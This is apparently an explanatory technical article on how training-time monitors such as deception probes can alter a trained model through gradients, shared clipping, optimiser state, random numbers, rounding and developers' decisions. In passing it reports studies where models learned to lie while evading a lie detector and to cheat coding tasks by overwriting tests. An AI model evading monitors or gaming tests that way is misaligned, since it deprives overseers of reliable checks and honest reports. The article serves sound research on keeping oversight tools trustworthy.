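# When training-time monitors change what a model learns

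## What training-time monitors are and what it means for one to change the model

A training-time monitor is any instrument developers attach to an AI model during training. Some monitors only record what happens inside the model. Others feed their findings back into training, as a penalty or a data filter, or directly alter the model's internal state. Developers use monitors to catch unwanted habits, such as lying or cheating on tests, while those habits are still forming. But a finished model depends on everything that happened during its training, including the monitor.

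Suppose a team about to train a language model adds a deception probe to the run. A probe is a small classifier that takes in numbers from inside the model, called activations, and returns a score, here from 0 for honest to 1 for deceptive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model itself believes to be false, then tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. Given one sabotaging step and one innocent step at random, the strongest probe scored the sabotaging step higher 98.7% of the time. The best monitor that read only the agent's actions did so 97.7% of the time, at far greater cost. Large developers already monitor model internals during training. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement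 learning transcripts.

After the run ends, the team asks whether the finished model is the one it would have got without the probe. OpenAI faced a similar question in 2026, after it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in some training runs, including those of several released models. OpenAI found no clear loss in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the incident would otherwise have caused.

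### How training works

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights, often billions of stored numbers, stay fixed while it processes an input. The numbers it computes from that input are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each position in the text has a running list of activations called the residual stream, which many probes read. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and altering model internals.

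Training adjusts a model's weights through many small updates. In each update, the model makes a prediction, and a loss function measures its error as a single number. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimiser shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so a small early difference can grow over the run.

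In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards instead of imitating correct text. It writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward, and the update makes the better ones more likely. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) uses a version in which each response gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose four attempts at a problem earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the two correct answers get advantages of 0.5 and become more likely, while the other two get −0.5 and become less likely. If a monitor flags the first correct answer and takes away its point, the average drops to 0.25 and the advantages become −0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. Training now discourages an answer it would have reinforced and reinforces the other correct one more strongly, even though no gradient passes through the monitor.

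### What the instruments do

The same deception probe can enter this process in several ways, and the wiring matters more than the probe.

The mildest arrangement uses a hook, which is code that runs at a chosen point in the network, to pass a copy of the activations to the probe while the model continues running. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares such probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. It suggests using a stop-gradient, an operation that lets a value through but blocks the learning signal on its way back, to keep the probe's learning from affecting the model.

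Alternatively, the team can add an auxiliary loss, an extra term that the optimiser reduces along with the loss on the main task. Inception v3, one of the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, already had a side branch that makes its own prediction partway through the network and contributes to training. Developers can discard the branch afterwards, but its influence on the weights remains. To do something similar with a deception probe, the team would add the probe's score to the loss. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, warns in the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that this gives the model strong gradient signals on how to break the probe.

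Some instruments change the activations. Steering, for example, adds a vector to them or removes a direction from them to change behaviour, and if it stays on during training, the weights adapt to it. The same hook can measure activations or change them, and Zhang and colleagues complain that the literature often blurs the line between diagnostic tools and interventions.

Finally, developers can use an instrument to score what the model produces, then use the scores to set the reward or select the training data. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards*, using probe readings as the reward for reducing hallucinations. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared penalizing flagged responses with "screening", which drops them from training.

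A monitor can have a large effect on what a model learns without ever reading the activations of the model in training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector only to help label examples before the main training began, and it read only the original model's activations. The simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and usually rejected a lie that the detector caught. After reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh attempts, some of the resulting models lied in over 85% of their answers and evaded the detector. The same method produced honest models when the detector was more sensitive or the penalty for straying from the starting model was stronger. Training on fixed pairs of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

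### Three meanings of "changed"

The team's question can now be put more exactly. Let *s* be the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data. Write M₀(*s*) for the model that training produces without the probe and M₁(*s*) for the model it produces with it. "The probe changed the model" might then mean any of the following:

- **The digits differ.** For some seed, the weights of M₀(*s*) and M₁(*s*) are not bitwise identical, that is, equal in every stored digit.
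- **This model behaves differently.** For the seed the team actually used, M₁(*s*) answers some prompts differently from M₀(*s*).
- **The distribution shifts.** Across many seeds, the models that training tends to produce with the probe differ from those it tends to produce without it.

Digits can differ simply because computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects its last digits. A machine that keeps three significant figures and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 101. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run built so that outsiders can audit any step, therefore distinguishes determinism (the same result each time on the same machine) from bitwise reproducibility (the same result on different hardware too). Auditors need exact equality, and it is also useful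 to the team, because if the weights match in every digit, the probe did not change that run's model. Large projects use determinism too. For example, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end.

If the digits do differ, this particular model's behaviour may differ a great deal. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them, and measured how often it admitted failure when it had failed. In one experiment they kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch of work. This changes the order of additions, which would not affect the result in exact arithmetic. Across six such splits, the rate of admission ranged from 0.186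 to 0.848, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. Repeating a run with the same split reproduced it bit for bit in all five attempts.

So if the team's probe disturbs a few digits, the team may well get a model with noticeably different habits, but that would be very little evidence about the effect of probes. Feng and colleagues also ran the same procedure with 20 different seeds and no monitor, and the admission rate ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. A probe could change every model, in the sense that M₁(*s*) never behaves like M₀(*s*), and still leave the distribution of models unchanged. It would only have reshuffled which seed leads to which model, much as a new seed would.

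For safety, the main concern is usually whether the probe changes the distribution of models that training could produce. The team can test the model it has, and any bad habits matter equally whether they came from the probe or from chance. But testing one model can't settle whether to use the probe again. If the probe leaves the distribution unchanged, dropping it would make the next model no safer on average. If it shifts the distribution towards, say, models that lie in ways the probe misses, it will do so run after run, and the probe will be the team's least effective tool for detecting the problem. This is a large part of why some researchers want to keep interpretability tools out of training and save them as a test that the model has never trained against. Nanda presents that argument fairly in the same essay, but doubts whether the tools are reliable enough yet to serve as such a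 test, and wants more research into how easily training breaks them.

The distribution can also shift without a change in the average. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed but well-formed answers, the average admission rate hardly changed in the small model, but its standard deviation across 20 runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089. A monitor with the opposite effect would make extreme models more common without changing the average.

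### Changed or misread

An unusual probe reading is weak evidence that the model changed, because probes also make mistakes on unmodified models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) points to false alarms on honest answers and to probes that rely on spurious correlations.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case that makes the mistake easy to see. A model is told a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could have learned to read either one. On a model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, such a probe ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards (0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation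 scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, and the first probe's score was not evidence that training had taught the model to hide the truth. Because the prompt stated the secret bit, the second probe may simply have read a retained copy of it.

Refitting a probe also causes problems. Jayabahu gave one model 14 different system prompts without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each prompt scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. A team that refits its deception probe at every checkpoint could therefore mistake large effects of refitting for changes in the model.

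A monitor can also misread a model and change it in the same run. Wong and colleagues trained a model on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a probe fired. Cheating first spread through answers that the probe missed even when it read the original model's activations for the same text. The activations themselves moved only later. This movement is called representation drift, and it is measured as the change in a fixed probe's score on the same text when the trained model's activations replace the original's. In another set of runs, a better-targeted probe largely suppressed the cheating, so the training would have looked successful from the model's behaviour alone, but the drift still reached −0.32 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale.

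### Is reading alone harmless?

Many researchers start from the view that monitoring a model during training does not change it. Alain and Bengio state that their probes do not affect training, and their reasoning holds for this setup. Copying a number leaves the original in place, and with the stop-gradient, the model receives the same updates it would have received without the probe. They also recognized that this would no longer be true if the model were trained to make its layers less useful to probes, which they wrote would mean "feeding a strange kind of signal back to the model".

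Engineers who work closer to the hardware tend to expect any measurement to disturb something. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), about a compiler for AI chips, describes a bug that disappeared under inspection. The compiler had fused several operations into one, which skipped a rounding step and produced a wrong answer. Splitting the operations apart to inspect them sent the intermediate values through 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding and corrected the answer. Ke and colleagues found that such details can decide whether training works. Their system used one program to generate responses and another to compute updates, and each could run with or without this sort of compilation. Training was stable when the two settings matched, but when they differed, accuracy rose for a while and then collapsed, although both programs had started from the same weights.

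These two views are mostly about different things, the first about the learning signal, which a well-isolated probe leaves unchanged, and the second about digits. Changing the digits is often equivalent to taking another draw from the same distribution. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, however, a difference in arithmetic pushed training in a consistent direction, and with default settings, all four models they trained collapsed. A probe that forced only one of the two programs out of its compiled mode might have the same effect, even if it sent the model no signal.

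Two kinds of control help to separate these possibilities. A sham run is a training run that carries the instrument without its supposed active ingredient, such as a penalty that fires at random instead of on deception. A shadow monitor runs on a separate copy of the model, or on saved data, and feeds nothing back into the training run. Alain and Bengio did something close to this for speed when they saved a trained image classifier's activations to disk and fitted their probes to the saved data. A monitor that reads a separate copy is not a shadow monitor if its outputs affect training. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, for example, read only the original model, but its outputs were used to help choose the training labels.

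## Tracing every path from the monitor back to the weights

Before paying for any control runs, the team can check on paper and in code for paths from the deception probe to the weights. This audit costs very little compared with a training run. The team lists everything that goes into a weight update and asks whether the probe could change each item.

In most training programs, one update has roughly this form:

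θ_new = θ − η · A(c · g)

Here θ stands for the weights of the backbone, which is the model being trained, and g is the gradient. The factor c shrinks gradients that are too large, A is the optimiser's processing, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient depends on the batch of data, the random numbers drawn during the step, and any state the software keeps from earlier steps. A monitor can affect the weights only by changing one of these things or the arithmetic that computes them. A stop-gradient, the standard precaution, blocks only the route through g.

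### What a stop-gradient removes

Suppose the team trains the probe alongside the backbone, with a single loss for both:

L = L_task(θ) + λ · L_probe(h(θ), φ)

The activations h depend on the backbone's weights, φ stands for the probe's own weights, and λ sets how much the probe's loss counts. By the chain rule, the backbone's gradient is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L_task/∂θ + λ · (∂L_probe/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The last term is the probe's direct contribution. It multiplies how fast the probe's loss changes with the activations by how fast the activations change with the weights. If those rates are 0.2 and 3 for some weight, and λ is 1, the probe adds 0.6 to that weight's gradient.

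A stop-gradient replaces h with sg(h), which has the same value but a derivative defined to be zero. The 3 becomes a 0, so the whole term is exactly zero at every step and for any λ. The probe still learns, because its own gradient, λ · ∂L_probe/∂φ, doesn't pass through the blocked connection.

Starting the probe's weights at zero is a weaker substitute. *LION-DG* (2026) proves that an auxiliary classifier with zero weights sends no gradient into the backbone, because that gradient is multiplied by those weights. But the classifier's first update normally moves its weights away from zero, and gradient can then reach the backbone.

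Alain and Bengio built this separation into their probes, which are linear classifiers that predict the label from one layer's activations. They suggest managing the probe's parameters separately from the model's as an alternative to the stop-gradient. Developers still use the same construction. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026) attach small networks to the hidden states of text-generating diffusion models. One reason they give for the stop-gradient is that it protects the main model's training, although their experiments used models that had already finished training.

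He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *GrowMTP* how much the stop-gradient can matter during reinforcement learning. They trained a draft head, a small add-on that guesses upcoming tokens so that the model can generate text faster. It isn't a monitor, but it connects to the model in the same way. When gradients from the head's loss could reach the backbone, a 4-billion-parameter model scored zero on all six held-out benchmarks after 200 steps. With those gradients blocked, scores stayed within about six points of a run whose head was frozen, which rules out a collapse but not a small effect. The collapsed models also had the best draft-head results, with 3.99 tokens accepted per cycle out of a possible 4, so a team that looked only at that figure would have picked a collapsed model.

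A stop-gradient protects only the weights upstream of it. A loss computed through a layer that the monitor shares with the model can update that layer even when the activations going into it are detached. The head in He et al. reuses the backbone's embedding and output layers, and one of the probes in Dilip et al. shares the layer that turns activations into words. Dilip et al. therefore pass the gradient through the shared layer without updating its weights.

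To check the code, the team backpropagates the probe's loss alone and confirms that every backbone weight, including any borrowed one, receives a gradient of exactly zero. The team should run this check in the real training program, since a simplified copy may be connected differently.

### Shared gradient clipping

Training programs usually clip gradients so that one bad batch can't change the weights too much. If the gradient's norm (its length) exceeds a limit, the program scales the whole gradient down to that limit. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_*, a standard clipping function, computes one norm over the gradients of all the parameters it receives, as if those gradients formed a single vector. If the team passes it the backbone and probe parameters together, that norm includes the probe's gradient.

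Suppose the backbone's gradient has norm 0.8, the detached probe's has norm 1.5, and the clipping limit is 1.0. The joint norm is √(0.8² + 1.5²) = √2.89 = 1.7, so the program multiplies both gradients by 1/1.7, or about 0.59, which shrinks the backbone's norm from 0.8 to 0.47. Without the probe, the norm would be 0.8, which is under the limit, and the program would not scale the gradient.

The backbone's gradient keeps its direction, so under plain gradient descent the probe has cut the learning rate for that step by 41%. The size of the cut changes during training. If the probe learns its task and its gradient norm falls to 0.3, the joint norm is 0.85 and the clipping stops. If instead the team doubles λ, the probe's norm becomes 3.0 and the clipping factor drops to 0.32. λ therefore affects the backbone through clipping, although it had no effect on the direct term. If the probe's gradient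 contains an infinite value, the joint norm is infinite and the backbone's gradient is scaled to zero.

In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured this path in small two-player games. They continued training players that had already learned to cooperate and counted how often cooperation broke down. Each player had a value head, which predicts future reward from layers it shares with the part that chooses actions. In one version, a stop-gradient prevented the head's loss from updating the shared layers. Multiplying all rewards by a constant left the best strategies unchanged but gave the head larger errors and therefore larger gradients.

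The stop-gradient kept the gradient from the value head into the shared layers at exactly zero. But as the reward multiplier rose from 0.25 to 4, the head's own gradient norm grew from 2.7 to 98, and the joint clipping factor fell from 0.36 to 0.010. In a version with no value head, the factor was 1. The players' learning signal hardly changed, with a norm of about 0.15 throughout.

Cooperation broke down in 3 of 60 detached runs at the lowest multiplier and 4 of 60 at the highest. When the head's gradient could reach the shared layers, cooperation broke down in all 60 runs at the highest multiplier. So a clipping factor can fall about 36-fold with little effect on cooperation, at least in a small game with the Adam optimiser.

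Training for larger models has the same problem. *S3AC* (2026) describes training a language model to predict how well answers will turn out. The gradient of a newly added output head dominated the joint norm, so clipping shrank the much smaller backbone gradients. Part of the remedy was to raise the clipping limit from 1 to 10. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) found that clipping was active on 99.7% of steps when fine-tuning Gemma-4, but on only 18% after a stop-gradient blocked one path. However, *FoAViS* (2026) compares versions of a vision system trained with and without a stop-gradient, and concludes that neither clipping nor the optimiser's stored state is likely to explain the difference in performance.

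The team can measure the path's effect in the run it already has. At each step it logs the backbone's norm and the joint norm, then computes the clipping factor from each. The ratio of the two factors is the extra shrinkage caused by the probe, so if they are equal at every step, the path had no effect in that run.

### Why Adam hides some of this and not the rest

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. If every gradient in the run is multiplied by 0.59, m and √v are both multiplied by 0.59 too, so the factor cancels and the step stays the same. Kingma and Ba list this insensitivity to rescaling among the method's advantages in *Adam* (2014).

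The factor cancels only if it stays the same over the whole history, but a probe's clipping factor applies at some steps and not others. The two averages also cover different spans. With common settings, m mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and v the last thousand, so when the scale changes, m adjusts quickly while v still reflects the old scale.

A formula in *CreditFilter* (2026) shows the size of the effect for a weight whose gradient is constant until it is multiplied by k after t₀ steps. The update n steps later, relative to what it would have been, is

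F = [1 + (k − 1)a₁] / √[1 + (k² − 1)a₂], where aⱼ = (1 − βⱼⁿ)/(1 − βⱼ^(t₀+n))

and β₁ and β₂ set the lengths of the two memories. Suppose that the probe has held the backbone's gradient at 0.59 of its proper size for 1,000 steps, and then the team removes it. The gradient jumps by a factor of 1.7. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the backbone's update is 1.60 times its former size 30 steps later, still 1.10 times after 1,000 steps, and 1.01 times after 3,000. A probe that switches on and off, or whose gradient spikes on certain batches, keeps restarting this process.

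Adam also adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Scaling all gradients by 0.01 has the same effect as making ε 100 times larger, which matters for weights whose gradients are already tiny.

Clipping the backbone and the probe in two separate calls removes the path, because the backbone's clipping factor then depends only on the backbone's own gradient. *TBGC* (2023) similarly clips each task's gradient separately when training one vision model on several tasks. The backbone and the probe can still share an Adam optimiser, because Adam keeps separate averages for each weight. This is the setup used by He and colleagues, with separate learning rates for the head and the backbone. Separate learning rates do not separate the clipping, so the team has to check the clipping call itself.

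### Random numbers and leftover state

A training program's "random" numbers come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence for each seed, and many parts of the program may share one generator. Suppose the backbone uses the first four numbers in its first training step and the next four in its second. If the probe draws two numbers between those steps, the backbone's second step gets the 7th to 10th numbers instead of the 5th to 8th. Dropout, which disables random units of the network during training, may then disable different units. The backbone may also see the data in a different order or, in reinforcement learning, write different answers.

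Probes can easily draw from the random number generator that the backbone uses. The probe in *GRADE* (2026), which looks for gaps in a language model's knowledge, starts from random weights and applies dropout to half the units in its hidden layers. If such a probe were trained during a run and used the shared generator, it would draw new numbers at every step. The effect is usually equivalent to changing the seed. Resetting the shared seed is worse. If a monitor set it to 42 at every checkpoint to make its own readings repeatable, the backbone would reuse the same stretch of random numbers after each checkpoint.

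The fix is to give the monitor its own random number generator, or to save the shared generator's state before the monitor runs and restore it afterwards. Hao and colleagues took this precaution, so their evaluations did not advance the random numbers used in training.

Extra forward passes can also change a model's stored state without any gradient. Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the current batch's mean and variance and keeps running averages of both for use after training. These averages update whenever data passes through the network in training mode. Suppose a running mean moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's mean, and training batches average 0. If the team also runs a batch of test examples that average 5 in training mode after every training batch, the running mean settles between about 2.4 and 2.6. Training looks normal because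 it uses each batch's own mean, but the finished model uses the running mean, which should be close to 0.

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) describes a good routine for a monitor that makes its own passes and computes its own gradients. The monitor switches the model to evaluation mode, which turns off dropout, and does not change the weights. It clears the gradients after each measurement and returns the model to training mode before the next update. Many programs would otherwise add the leftover gradients to that update, and a model left in evaluation mode would continue training without dropout.

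Language models rarely use batch normalisation, but low-precision training gives them a similar weakness. To store activations in 8 or 4 bits, software called a quantiser scales them to fit the available range. Finding the best scale for the current activations takes extra time, so some quantisers use a scale based on maximum values recorded during earlier calls. Each call also records its own maximum, which affects the scale used in the next call.

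*When Activation Checkpointing Calls a Stateful Quantizer Twice*, a developer's report on NVIDIA's forum, describes how this went wrong in a custom training program. To save memory, the program discarded some activations and recomputed them when it needed them for the gradient. The recomputation called the quantiser a second time, using a scale that had already changed, and updated the scale again. The only visible sign was an occasional huge gradient. The developer fixed the problem by saving the scale from the first pass and reusing it in the second without updating it. Activations from the two passes then matched bit for bit at all ten steps checked.

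A monitor that runs the model on a separate set of examples could trigger the same fault even in a program that handles recomputation correctly, because the monitor's pass looks like ordinary new data. The fix also depends on where the program keeps the scale. In the developer's 4-bit version, all layers shared one scale, and saving it made things worse. The program skipped 18 of 20 updates until each layer had its own scale.

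One test covers most of these paths. The team records everything the training program stores (weights, gradients, optimiser averages, running statistics, quantiser scales, the random generator's state and the training mode), runs the monitor once, and checks that nothing outside the monitor has changed. The test won't catch shared clipping, which acts later in the step. It also won't show whether the monitor's hooks changed how the model was compiled, which can alter rounding. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) describes how hooks can affect compilation.

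### Memory and people

Monitors take up memory that the backbone could have used. Alain and Bengio found that a single probe on an early layer of Inception v3 could need several gigabytes, more than the whole model. Probes on language models tend to be much smaller, but the activations they read also take up memory. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte activations per token in each layer, storing them for one 8,192-token response takes about 2 gigabytes.

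If the run no longer fits in memory, an engineer may halve the batch size. This doubles the variance of the gradient estimate and, for a fixed amount of data, doubles the number of updates. In reinforcement learning, the engineer might instead cut the number of answers per prompt from eight to four, so the program compares each answer with a noisier average. Splitting the batch into smaller pieces and adding up their gradients avoids both changes but still affects rounding.

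It is better to shrink the monitor. Alain and Bengio suggest reading a fixed random subset of the activations, or averaging over regions of an image. He et al. leave the backbone's batch unchanged but process their draft head's training data in chunks, weighting the results so that the total gradient is the same as from one large pass.

The remaining path runs through the developers' decisions. Alain and Bengio expected researchers to act on probe results, and that is often the reason for using a probe. But if someone sees a high deception score and lowers the learning rate, restarts from an earlier checkpoint or stops the run, the probe has affected the final model, even if its gradient never reached the weights.

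Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, automate this kind of decision. Their models combine inputs such as sound and video, and tend to neglect one of them. A probe on each input's activations, with a stop-gradient and its own optimiser, measures how useful those activations are. The program multiplies the gradients for the weaker input by a factor of between 1 and 2. On an emotion-recognition benchmark, adding this to an existing balancing method raised average accuracy by 2.31 percentage points over five seeds, to 71.45%. Although the probes sent no gradient to the backbone, their readings changed what it learned by scaling its gradients, as the researchers intended.

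A person choosing between checkpoints has a similar influence, and the chosen checkpoint's score can also be misleading. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally honest and their deception scores differ only through normally distributed noise. The lowest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the chosen checkpoint will look better than it is. If the scores differ because some checkpoints deceive in ways the probe misses, choosing the lowest score favours those checkpoints.

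The team can't remove this path and still use the probe to make decisions, but it can keep observation separate from decision-making. If the probe is only for observation, the people running the training shouldn't see its scores until the run is over. If they need to act on the scores, they should write down the rules beforehand, log every decision, and evaluate the chosen checkpoint with a test that wasn't used to choose it.

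| Path | Symptom | Check | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through activations or a borrowed layer | The probe's loss moves backbone weights | Backpropagate the probe's loss alone and look for any nonzero backbone gradient | Add a stop-gradient; keep the probe's loss from updating borrowed layers |
| Joint clipping | Backbone updates shrink when the probe's gradient grows | Log the clipping factor with and without the probe's gradient | Clip the backbone and the probe separately |
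| Random numbers | Dropout, data order or sampled answers differ from an unmonitored run | Compare the generator's state before and after the monitor runs | Give the monitor its own generator |
| Running statistics | Training looks normal but the finished model performs oddly | Compare stored averages before and after the monitor runs | Use evaluation mode for extra passes, then restore training mode |
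| Stateful quantiser | Occasional huge gradients; recomputed activations don't match | Count scale updates per training step | Reuse the saved scale and block updates during extra passes |
| Memory | Smaller batches, or fewer answers per prompt | Compare the settings of monitored and unmonitored runs | Shrink the monitor or process its data in chunks |
| Developers' choices | The chosen checkpoint looks better on the probe than on other tests | Log who saw the scores and what they then decided | Hide scores until the run ends, or fix decision rules in advance |

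## How activation logging can change the arithmetic of training

Even if the team gives its deception probe a stop-gradient, its own random number generator and separate clipping, the finished weights may still differ from those of an unmonitored run. The code that copies activations for the probe can change how the computer rounds them.

### How a copy can move a rounding step

Large training runs often store activations in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can represent only even numbers. GPUs often calculate in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, and round to BF16 when they write a result to memory.

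In ordinary "eager" execution, PyTorch runs each operation separately, so it rounds after each one. A compiler can fuse several operations into one kernel, which is a single program on the GPU. The fused kernel can keep the intermediate values in FP32 and round only its final output. For an operation f followed by an operation g, Ke and colleagues write the two cases like this:

Separate: round(g(round(f(x))))

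Fused: round(g(f(x)))

A rounding-location mismatch occurs when a fused kernel and separate operations round at different points in the same calculation. Suppose f adds 0.75 to 300 and g subtracts 300. The fused kernel doesn't round the intermediate result, so it returns 0.75. The separate operations first round 300.75 to 300, the nearest number that BF16 can store, and then return 0.

Most differences are far smaller, but later operations can magnify them. *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, gives a two-line function that multiplies two numbers, subtracts the product from itself and takes the exponential of the result. The answer should be 1, which eager execution returns. The compiled version returned infinity because it rounded only one copy of the product, so rounding less often does not always give a better answer.

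A logging hook can turn the fused case into the separate one. PyTorch developer Edward Yang (ezyang, 2025) explains in *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)* that when the compiler can't handle a line of code, it makes a "graph break", running that line outside the compiled code and compiling the parts before and after it separately. Print statements and other logging calls often cause such breaks. Any activation that crosses the break has to leave the first kernel, and it gets rounded if the program stores it in BF16. Compilation can also change the order of additions or the choice of matrix multiplication kernel, so a break may affect more than one rounding step.

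Copying a value does not always have this effect. The main danger is a hook in the middle of a compiled region. In eager training, the program has already rounded each result before a hook can copy it. If the team compiles each layer separately, the values that pass between layers are normally in BF16 already, so a hook there should be fairly safe. One fused kernel that Ke and colleagues inspected adds a layer's output to the residual stream and then normalises the sum. It stores a BF16 copy of the sum for later layers but normalises the unrounded version, so a logger that reads the stored copy need not change anything, although the logged values will differ slightly from those the kernel normalised.

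### When two programs round in different places

Changing where rounding happens can do the most damage in reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the answers and another computes the updates. Ke and colleagues used vLLM to generate answers and Hugging Face Transformers to recompute each token's probability and train the model. Their update rule compared the training program's new probabilities with its earlier ones, so it could not correct for the different probabilities vLLM had given the same tokens.

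They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each of 64 problems per step, and tried all four combinations of compiled and eager execution:

| Generation | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Compiled | Stable |
| Eager | Eager | Stable |
| Compiled | Eager | Accuracy rose, then collapsed |
| Eager | Compiled | Accuracy rose, then collapsed |

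The collapse occurred because the training and generation programs produced different results. The extra rounding in eager execution was not enough to cause it. When training was eager and generation was compiled, switching generation to eager as well restored stability, even though both programs then rounded more often.

Ke and colleagues then found three places where compiled generation kept values in FP32 but eager training rounded them: the step that encodes word positions for attention (RoPE), the gated activation in each feed-forward block (SwiGLU), and the addition to the residual stream together with the normalisation that follows. They changed the training program to keep FP32 values within those regions and left everything else unchanged, including the matrix multiplications and the generation program.

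Aligning all three regions prevented the collapse in all four Qwen-family models, and aligning RoPE alone was also enough. The smallest model showed the same pattern on a second mathematics dataset.

| Change to training | Cut in disagreement between the programs | Extra time for forward and backward passes | Extra memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE aligned | 3.4–22.1% | 0.90–2.04% | None |
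| All three regions aligned | 9.1–25.5% | 5.33–10.92% | 0.41–0.89 GiB |

These figures cover three of the four models and measure disagreement as the average gap between the two programs' log probabilities for each token, before any training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was about 0.00065 per token, which added up to 3.65 over an average response. Since e^3.65 is about 38, vLLM gave its own responses, on a geometric average, roughly 38 times the probability that the training program gave them. With all three regions aligned, the same calculation gives a factor of about 15.

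In Qwen3-1.7B, aligning RoPE reduced the numerical gap by only 3.4% but still kept training from collapsing. Aligning SwiGLU alone made the gap slightly larger in two of the three models. A team therefore can't judge whether a logger is harmless from the average size of the numerical difference it causes. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places may affect the updates much more than errors in others.

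Their measurements also give a reason to doubt that rounding always behaves like random noise. If values are spread evenly across the gaps between the numbers BF16 can store, whatever the size of the gap, the rounding errors average out to zero. Outputs of matrix multiplications came close to this even spread, scoring below 0.001 on a measure of unevenness in typical layers. Sums in the residual stream, which many probes read, scored 0.44 to 0.47. An uneven spread could push errors in one direction, but Ke and colleagues did not show that it caused the collapses.

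vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* adds some support from a different setup. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on school mathematics problems with generation and training matched bit for bit. The matched run reached a higher reward than one in which the two programs used different kernels, although the comparison covered only 100 steps.

### From execution modes to hooks

Ke and colleagues varied execution modes and rounding locations but did not test monitoring hooks, so any conclusion about hooks is an inference. The inference is plausible if the team compiles both programs and then adds a hook that splits the RoPE calculation in the training program only, because that would recreate a mismatch in the region that mattered most in Ke and colleagues' experiments. A hook that splits some other region might have no noticeable effect, and the experiments don't show how many splits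 it would take to destabilise training.

Ordinary supervised training avoids this danger because there is no second program whose results could differ, but where values are rounded can still affect the gradients. PyTorch's *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100*, a note on a 2026 code change, describes a small image model that failed an accuracy check when compiled for training in FP16, another 16-bit format. Some of its gradients were close to zero. The fix was a setting that makes the compiler round where eager execution would.

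In the forum post *NaNs with torch.compile (inductor, mode="reduce-overhead"), OOM with backend="cudagraphs*, a developer describes a very large model that began producing NaNs, which mark invalid numbers, after some training steps. The developer added print statements and assertions to find the source, but these often caused graph breaks, and the NaNs usually disappeared.

The anecdote fits the rounding explanation but is weak evidence for it. The default compiled mode worked, and the failures appeared only in a mode that also uses CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it. According to NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, replay skips ordinary Python code inside the recorded region and does not update values that should change between steps. The print statements may have fixed an error of that kind. The developer also could not share the code or reproduce the problem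 on one machine.

### Logging without splitting the graph

The team could avoid graph breaks by turning compilation off, but it would lose the speedup from compilation, which Yang puts at typically 1.5 to 2 times. Telling the compiler to skip the logging function sacrifices less speed, but the function then runs eagerly in the middle of compiled code. PyTorch's *Introducing debug-graph-breaks* (2026) describes this as the fix an AI coding assistant typically suggests for a print statement, and recommends keeping the operation in the graph instead.

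PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* describes a set of tools released by 2026 for doing that:

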